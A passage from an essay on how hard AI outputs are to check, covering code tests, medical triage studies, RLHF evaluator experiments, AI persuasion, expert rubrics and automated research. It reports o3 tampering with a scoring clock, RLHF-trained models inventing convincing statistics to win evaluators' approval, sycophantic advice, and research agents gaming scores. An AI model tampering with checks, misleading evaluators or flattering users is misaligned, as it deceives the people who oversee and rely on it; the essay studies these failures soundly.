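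Proof is especially valuable for precise properties whose absence tests can barely detect, such as differential privacy. This means adding carefully chosen random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from them whether any one person's data was included. Slightly wrong noise looks like correct noise, and researchers have broken real systems by exploiting how computers round decimals. Amazon's cloud business now uses noise generators whose correctness a team proved in more than 12,000 lines of Lean.

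### Cheap and expensive properties of code

Whether code is cheap to check therefore depends on which property people want.

| Property | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right output on given cases | Run the tests | Other inputs, and code written to fit the tests |
| Memory safety | A compiler that enforces it, or a proof | Code exempt from the rules, and faults in the runtime |
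| Speed | Time the program on sample work | Other work, and code that tampers with the timer |
| Right output on every input | Prove it against a specification | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Maintainability | Ask experienced reviewers, then wait | Changes that nobody expected to need |
| Security in use | Ask experts to attack it | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Fitness for purpose | Let people use it | Needs that appear later |

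The first three checks usually take seconds or minutes and need no expert once somebody has set them up. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory it should. Rust's compiler enforces this automatically, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe" to bypass the rules. According to Lean, those sections account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Timing a program is just as easy, but the timer has to be somewhere the generator cannot access. In an earlier METR evaluation, o3 altered the clock function that the scoring program relied on.

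Maintainability is hard to check because it depends on what other people will later need to change. He et al. summarise conflicting evidence. One study found that developers rewrite agent-written code more often, while a controlled experiment found that new developers had no extra difficulty extending code written with AI help. Asking maintainers for a quick opinion is faster than waiting for later changes, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

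A program's security in use depends on its surroundings as well as its code. A company can prove that its login page never reveals a password, but attackers can still take over customers' accounts if support staff reset passwords for anyone who sounds convincing.

Whether people choose to use a program is the nearest thing to a check on its fitness for purpose. Demirer and colleagues studied the use of new apps in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of these stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a small audience. The apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

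## Experiments on people judging advice and persuasion

People can try an app and delete it if it disappoints them, but they often get only one chance to act on advice. Suppose a woman with back pain asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, and it recommends six months of exercises instead. Whether this is good advice depends on her scans, her job and how much pain she can bear, and the answer may mention none of these. She will have to wait months to see whether her back improves, and even if it does, she won't know whether it would have improved faster with the operation.

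A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either the chatbot's advice or something else, which makes the two groups similar on average. But the trial measures only the chatbot's average effect, so it cannot show whether this woman got the right advice.

Some parts of the answer are easier to check. If it cites a study, a program can find out whether the study exists, and a reader can see whether it supports the claim. A pharmacist can compare a dose with the published maximum, and a calculator can confirm a sum. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general method of splitting an answer into separate statements and comparing each with a reference text. Such checks can catch invented sources and tenfold dosing errors. But a dose can't be fully checked without knowing the patient.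 Four grams of paracetamol a day is the usual maximum for a healthy adult but may be too much for someone with liver disease.

A recommendation depends on how the facts weigh against each other for a particular person, so it can be wrong even if every statement in the answer is true.

### Medical cases with known answers

ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, made this kind of mistake in a test by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In one case, a man with asthma had slightly raised carbon dioxide in his blood. The tool correctly described this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when he needed to go to an emergency department. A checker that looked only at individual facts would have accepted the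 statement about carbon dioxide.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with test results and one without. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors independently rated how urgently each patient needed care, on a four-level scale from staying home to going to an emergency department.

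The tool recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), but these responses covered only two illnesses. It underrated asthma attacks in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke and three other textbook emergencies, it underrated none. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still worrying, because it shows that a tool can underrate a less obvious emergency almost every time even if it never underrates well-known ones.

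Adding test results and measurements such as blood pressure raised the tool's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but did not improve its accuracy in emergencies. Most people at home don't have this information, and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that they may also leave out relevant facts they do know. The paper describes a chatbot designed to ask for those facts. This helps with the evidence condition if the person can answer the questions.

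The answer format can also change the error rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool choose one of four letters, whereas in normal use it can hedge or ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six leading models in four formats, including free conversation in a patient's own words. It concludes that the format affects how models behave, but it does not support the claim that natural conversation makes them good at triage. A model's error rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in conversation.

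Newer models still have this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, and its urgency ratings agreed most closely with the experts', but all three models made major safety errors, especially in high-risk cases.

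### What people do with advice

A model can be much more accurate on written cases than people are when they use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which users under-reported their symptoms and misapplied correct advice. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has the key facts and never right without them, users supply those facts 70% of the time, and they correctly follow good advice 80% of the time. Then only about half of the users do the right thing.

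Users are also imperfect checkers. In *But it sounded confident*, participants judged a chatbot's medical advice in various scenarios. They generally recognised accurate advice and often spotted errors, but missed some, particularly when the condition seemed ambiguous or low-risk. A tentative tone had little effect because participants still rated the chatbot as confident. Disclaimers made them slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied greatly between scenarios.

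These mistakes matter because people act on what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from people online, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Exposure to such advice made people less inclined to act considerately towards others. People may rate a sycophantic answer highly because it flatters them or agrees with them too readily, which is also why it is bad advice.

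Few studies follow users long enough to see whether advice helped. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) followed 81 people for seven weeks as they used a chatbot for diet coaching and nutritional counselling. It found no consistent improvement in how well they kept to their diets, how they felt about dieting or how much they used the chatbot. Ratings of the chatbot's answers would not have measured these outcomes. However, a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and a newer model might do better.

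A much larger study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), randomly assigned 5,960 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment with one of two specially designed agents or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated conversations with the specially designed agents as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and equally safe. Users of those agents also felt prepared more often. But the researchers surveyed users immediately after the conversation, before the appointment, so their answers don't show whether the appointments went better.

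Feeling better after a conversation can be a poor guide to later benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had people talk to AI systems over a month. Systems that tried to form a relationship with the user improved mood more in the moment than systems that avoided one, but the boost shrank with repeated use and brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing. Expert approval has a similar limitation. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both ordinary users and licensed therapists rated language models' answers above therapists' answers. The raters may have been right about which answers were clearer and kinder, but the study did not measure which ones helped.

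### Training models on human approval

AI developers have long used people's judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. If the raters make predictable mistakes, this training can teach the first model to exploit those mistakes.

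*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. It compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

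The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using ratings of earlier arguments about such passages and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

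| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used all their time with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

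The original reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed 27% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to find.

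These models were small even in 2024, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages don't apply to current systems or to careful experts. The programming signal was also deliberately weak. The experiment matters mainly because it shows that the selection condition applies to human checkers, whose false acceptance rate can rise sharply when training selects for their approval.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correct answers instead of the flawed signals. These models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less often. But developers can train this way only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. For other questions, developers would have to improve the judges, for example by giving them more time or help from another AI system.

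The researchers also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It did little better than chance on the model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead evaluators, although a similar earlier probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### Judges who are being persuaded

Wen's evaluators were at least trying to stand apart from the argument and judge it. In persuasion, the change in the judge's mind is the intended result, so the judge's approval may only show that the persuasion worked. Suppose an AI wins over 60% of listeners whether its case is right or wrong. In the formula for the share of accepted outputs that are good, $t$ and $f$ are then both 60%, and

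$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)} = p.$$

If 30% of the AI's cases are right, then 30% of the cases that listeners accept are also right, so their approval is no evidence that a case is right.

A persuader can easily check success by asking people's opinions before and after a conversation. Persuasion therefore has the features that, according to verifier's law, make a task easy to train AI on, even though the listener has no easy way to check whether the new opinion is better than the old one.

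*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI has become. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated, non-political topic.

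| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. No individual estimate for 275 people in these contests was higher than the AI's average.

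Another experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The amount donated is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the donors made a good decision.

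The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations among 13 groups, so they don't prove that extra false claims persuade people. But listeners were clearly bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as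 with true ones.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a more direct conflict between persuasion and accuracy. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

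The conflict may not be inevitable, because accuracy varied widely between models in the 2026 experiments, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Both studies show that checking facts on this scale is feasible. The later one used an automated system that picked out each claim and looked for evidence on the web. A similar system could block messages with false claims before anybody reads them. It could not easily stop an AI from giving 37 true reasons for a policy and leaving out the best reason against it, because every claim would be true.

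When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the AI might compare differently with a trusted friend or someone talking face to face. But a small lasting effect is enough to matter in a close vote, and a single conversation can be enough to get a donation or a signature.

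### Expert rubrics

Instead of relying on the recipient, researchers can ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer with points attached. Another expert or a language model then marks each answer against it. OpenAI's HealthBench is a prominent example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers 5,000 health conversations.

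For a question about a baby with a fever, a rubric might award 3 points for asking the baby's age, 3 for explaining how to take a temperature, 2 for advice about fluids, and 2 for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent medical care. It might also deduct 5 points for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. Marking an answer takes seconds, and the experts' rubric can be reused for every model that answers the question.

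The best argument for rubrics is that they can draw on outcomes researchers have already measured. Evidence from earlier patients, summarised in medical guidelines, already shows whether someone with a suspected stroke should go to hospital, so nobody has to wait for a new outcome to check that advice. A rubric that contains this guidance doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is. Much of the advice people ask for is routine, so rubrics for common questions could cover a lot of it. Such advice may be checkable enough for a wrapper, especially one that sends unfamiliar cases to a doctor.

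Some evidence suggests that models can do the grading. When Chandak and colleagues gave a language model the correct answer, it graded competition mathematics almost perfectly, far more reliably than when it had to judge alone. A good rubric gives the grader similar help. But it is much easier to decide whether two mathematical answers match than whether a reply "explains the risks clearly", so that result is probably the upper end of what a grader can achieve with a rubric.

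Agreement with human judges can also be a misleading sign of an automatic grader's accuracy, because the grader can make the same mistakes people do. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the verdicts of different human evaluators had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two easy tests that stood in for a human had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators, which is almost as high. The full test suite, which was the best measure of whether the programs worked, had a correlation of only 0.49 with them.

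Experts do not always agree either. Ramaswamy and colleagues report high agreement among their three doctors, who worked from published guidelines. But in half of the 60 case descriptions, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both medically reasonable, and the tool usually picked the less urgent one. A rubric that accepts both levels cannot detect a consistent lean towards too little care, but accepting only one would mean marking some reasonable advice as wrong.

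Adding up points can also hide a serious failure. An answer about the feverish baby could earn 8 out of 10 without mentioning urgent care, which might be the only part that matters. A wrapper would have to fail any answer that missed that criterion, however well it did on the rest. Averages across many conversations also hide failures. The survey of medical models reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. It also reports that their worst-case performance was a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency triage, and the tool still failed on nearly all of the asthma responses.

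Rubrics also leave out what their writers cannot observe. A rubric can award points for asking about a patient's other medicines, but it cannot check whether the patient remembered them all. Nor does it measure whether the patient followed the advice or benefited from it. For many questions outside medicine, such as whether to leave a job or end a marriage, experts have no body of trials to draw on. Their rubric can test whether the advice is thorough and considerate, but any points it gave for the recommendation itself would rest on their own opinions.

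### Advice without an answer key

Researchers could calculate the error rates in these experiments only because the right answers were already known. Wen and colleagues could count false acceptances because the reading questions had correct answers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues could count missed emergencies because guidelines define them. Without known answers, researchers can still measure how often people approve of advice or how often experts agree, but neither figure is an error rate.

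It would be risky to apply an error rate measured on questions with known answers to open questions. Experts can write an answer key for well-studied questions, but evaluators may also know more about these questions, and models may have seen the answers in training. Both would make advice look more reliable than it is on open questions, and these experiments cannot measure the size of that difference. The same problem arises when experts rate research proposals that nobody has carried out yet.

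Trials can partly fill the gap because they measure what happens to people, not whether the advice matched an answer key. But *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* describes a tradeoff in choosing which results to measure. Researchers can more easily trace a quick result, such as a booked appointment, to the AI's advice than a more important one, such as survival, which also depends on many other things.

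Detecting rare harms requires large trials. If 2% of people come to serious harm with ordinary advice and better advice would halve that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group, nearly sixty times as many as took part in the nutrition trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the harm takes a year to appear, the company may have replaced the model several times before the trial ends, and the new model's advice would need its own trial.

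## Follow-up studies of research ideas and directions

A research proposal is also advice about how to spend the next few months or years. AI systems can now write proposals in minutes, and readers have to judge them before anyone knows how the work will turn out. In a few studies, researchers have tested these judgements by carrying out the proposals.

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method cuts a speech recogniser's errors by a tenth. Another team can check whether the result is correct by rerunning the experiment, which might take a few days. Learning whether the result matters takes longer. The method may be too expensive to use or stop helping in larger systems, and other researchers may need years to adopt it or give up on it. Judging whether the method was the best use of effort is harder still. Collecting recordings of neglected accents might have achieved more, but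 finding out would require somebody to do that project too and wait to see whether its results mattered.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how much the effort of checking can vary. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day, because a sign error in one of them had broken an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Finding the error took a day, but nobody can tell that quickly which of the other 719 manuscripts mathematicians will still use in ten years.

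### Ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how well experts can judge research ideas from written descriptions. In an earlier study, 79 reviewers had scored ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The AI system was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated its ideas significantly more novel than human experts' ideas.

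For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose a topic, and the organisers randomly assigned them an idea on it without revealing its source. AI had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. Participants could change details of the experiments, such as which data to use, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up in a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

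| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which eliminated their lead. The human ideas ended up scoring slightly higher, but with only 43 projects that difference could easily be chance.

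The drop likely occurred because reviewers of the written ideas had mostly assumed the methods would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they were, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had raised before. Participants did not cause the drop by altering the AI ideas, since they made about three changes per project in both groups. Six AI ideas lost a planned study with human raters, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

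Individual ideas' scores on paper also correlated only weakly, in most cases, with their scores after execution, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. A laboratory that picked the AI ideas its experts found most exciting might have done no better than by picking at random.

The better check cost far more. The 43 participants worked for about 4,400 hours, while reviewing their papers took about 160. At the study's rates of pay, carrying out the ideas cost roughly $114,000 and the reviews $9,000, excluding computing costs.

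All the ideas were about prompting (better ways to word and arrange a model's instructions). Newer models may write better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the study also tested human judges, and there is less reason to think they have improved since. Even the later scores are opinions about four-page papers. They reflect whether a method worked, but not whether anyone later used it.

### Two committees judging the same papers

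Finished papers are easier to judge than proposals, but experts still disagree about them. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

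These two figures are consistent because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree about 250. Then each accepts 125 that the other rejects, and they agree on accepting only 125. If each committee had chosen its 250 papers at random, they would have agreed on about 62.5% of all papers, so 75% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

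In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions, and on accepting 94% of the papers rated highly enough for a talk. He is right that this is a lot of information for about a hundredth of the effort. But the agreement doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, because both committees may share the same tastes.

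In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 experiment, compared its reviewers' scores with later citations. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between the scores and how often a paper had been cited after seven years. They did find a correlation among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of importance, since people also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else does. Still, the result suggests that a few hours of review can filter out weak work without showing which of the remaining papers matter.

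### Open questions and measurable targets

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a more demanding check than conference review. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments.

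The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the work, called this "a huge leap". The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

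The agents faked nothing, dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. A checker that only reran the code would have passed both papers, even though the experiments were too narrow to support the conclusions and the authors saw little of interest in either paper.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, which Kirgis and colleagues consider a possible sign that AI can judge research better than it can produce it. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written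 reviews concentrate on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty.

A month later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported much better results with the same model. The agents tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, that already had public benchmarks. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

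The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one and ignoring another. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

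The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the problems. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

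The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so probably includes some luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unequal and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

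The measurable target probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. An agent with a score learns within an hour or so whether an idea helped, so a bad guess wastes little time. The agents studying personas and tables had to decide whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small, and they often decided badly. People had also already decided that deception was worth reducing and built benchmarks for it, so the agents working on it did not have to find a question that mattered.

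But the studies differed in other ways:

- Chen's agents worked in teams of five that shared their results and a survey of earlier research. In single runs without the shared results or the survey, scores were lower.
- They didn't need to be original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research. That is fine for fixing a model but might not get a paper into NeurIPS.
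- Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way.

The question about tables also suggests that measurability is an incomplete explanation. One can count how often a detector notices that data has changed, but the agent still failed, perhaps because nobody had prepared a trustworthy benchmark and it had to design its own tests. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same faults, so the original setup is unlikely to be the whole cause. It would help if alignment researchers reviewed the best methods from Chen's study as ordinary conference papers, alongside human work and without knowing which was which.

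Scoring also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Someone who knows the problem well therefore has to choose several good benchmarks, and that choice requires research judgement.

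### Research without a test

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explains why these results may not extend to all research. He distinguishes three kinds of work:

1. In some work, the goal is to raise a number, and anyone can see whether it went up.
2. In ordinary empirical science, researchers run experiments, explain the results and test new predictions. Judging this takes skill, but people have a good record of doing it.
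3. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the matter yet, so people have to think about the argument and decide whether it is good.

Carlsmith considers thinking through an argument a relatively weak way to check it. He is mainly concerned with alignment research, where conceptual work includes arguments about how future systems might become dangerous. Some conceptual ideas can later be checked by observation. Einstein's general theory of relativity began as a conceptual advance, but it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers measured that during an eclipse in 1919.

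Carlsmith also observes that people rarely judge research by its content alone. A reader trusts a string theory textbook partly because of who wrote it and how experts reviewed it. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get things right, and less evidence that an AI system is. A wrapper doesn't use such evidence, because its checker has to work without trusting the generator. People's past success in judging human research may therefore overstate how well they would judge AI research from its content alone.

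He is still fairly hopeful. AI could do large amounts of the empirical work first, including experiments on how to evaluate research, and people could use what they learn to automate the conceptual part.

In his 2023 talk, Leike made the broader claim that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to do. A reader who cannot find the flaw in a proposal may be able to confirm it once an AI assistant points it out. He added that if evaluation were not easier, somebody who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to rediscover the solution. This is a good argument against the view that evaluation is as hard as research. It doesn't show that evaluation takes little effort or that it is reliable, since bad ideas can convince people too. The same distinction divided Wentworth and Christiano.

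Leike's audience raised several points besides the exceptions from cryptography. He had proposed measuring whether AI assistants help by planting flaws in good answers and counting how many flaws people find with and without assistance. One listener objected that an assistant might recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. Others asked about his plan to use trusted assistants to check harder work, train better assistants on that work, and repeat the process. He accepted that some tasks are probably beyond the reach of any such process, and that nobody yet knew how to tell when to trust an assistant. But he thought the process might still produce an alignment method that worked on those tasks, much as mathematicians can prove facts about problems they cannot solve case by case.

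Planting flaws lets testers measure reviewers' error rate, which is usually unknown when research is checked. The method works best for errors of correctness, because a tester can slip a sign error into a proof but can't plant a bad research direction without already knowing which directions are bad.

Three years later, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that his team had made little progress on tasks that are both difficult and hard to score, despite working on them for much of 2025. He accepted that research taste, the ability to sense which questions are worth pursuing, might become a bottleneck. But he thought AI could compensate by trying many things and filtering the findings, and noted that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's time. This is only partly reassuring, because a topic chosen in an afternoon may determine the next year's work, and somebody still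 needs taste to filter the findings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's judgement is systematically flawed on some of these tasks, including steering a body of research. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them, but in alignment, a developer might release a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone found the error.

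They also worry about how people combine results. Ten studies that call a system safe may look like strong evidence, but if they all rely on the same misleading benchmark, they are wrong for the same reason. Proof kernels that share a mistake fail in the same way. A reviewer could check every study and still miss the shared flaw. The problem also affects Carlsmith's plan, because someone has to judge whether experiments on today's systems will apply to later ones.

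### Correct theorems that may not matter

Proof assistants have made it much easier to check whether a mathematical result is correct, so the harder question is whether it is important. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Fields Medalist Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics, The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution does, and a machine that reaches the solution too quickly may cut that exploration short.

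Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, questioned whether a theorem counts as proven if nobody can understand the proof.

The counterargument is that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands why it is true. For example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Mathematicians have proved many other results that assume the same hypothesis. A correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, even if it ran to millions of lines. Explanations can also come later, and mathematicians are now trying to explain the machine-checked proof of November 2026.

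Some mathematicians are also more worried about using AI too little than too much. Two days after Tao's lecture, Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, helped launch a Chinese alliance to develop AI for mathematics and warned that China was falling behind the United States. He was not replying to Tao. The alliance also plans to work on generating conjectures, which is closer to the exploration Tao wants to protect.

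The argument from usefulness is strong for the Riemann hypothesis because so many other results depend on it. Most theorems have far fewer results that depend on them, so more of their value has to come from the ideas in the proof. Tao's warning about lost exploration is harder to assess because nobody can observe what mathematicians would have discovered if AI had not solved a problem first.

### Directions not taken

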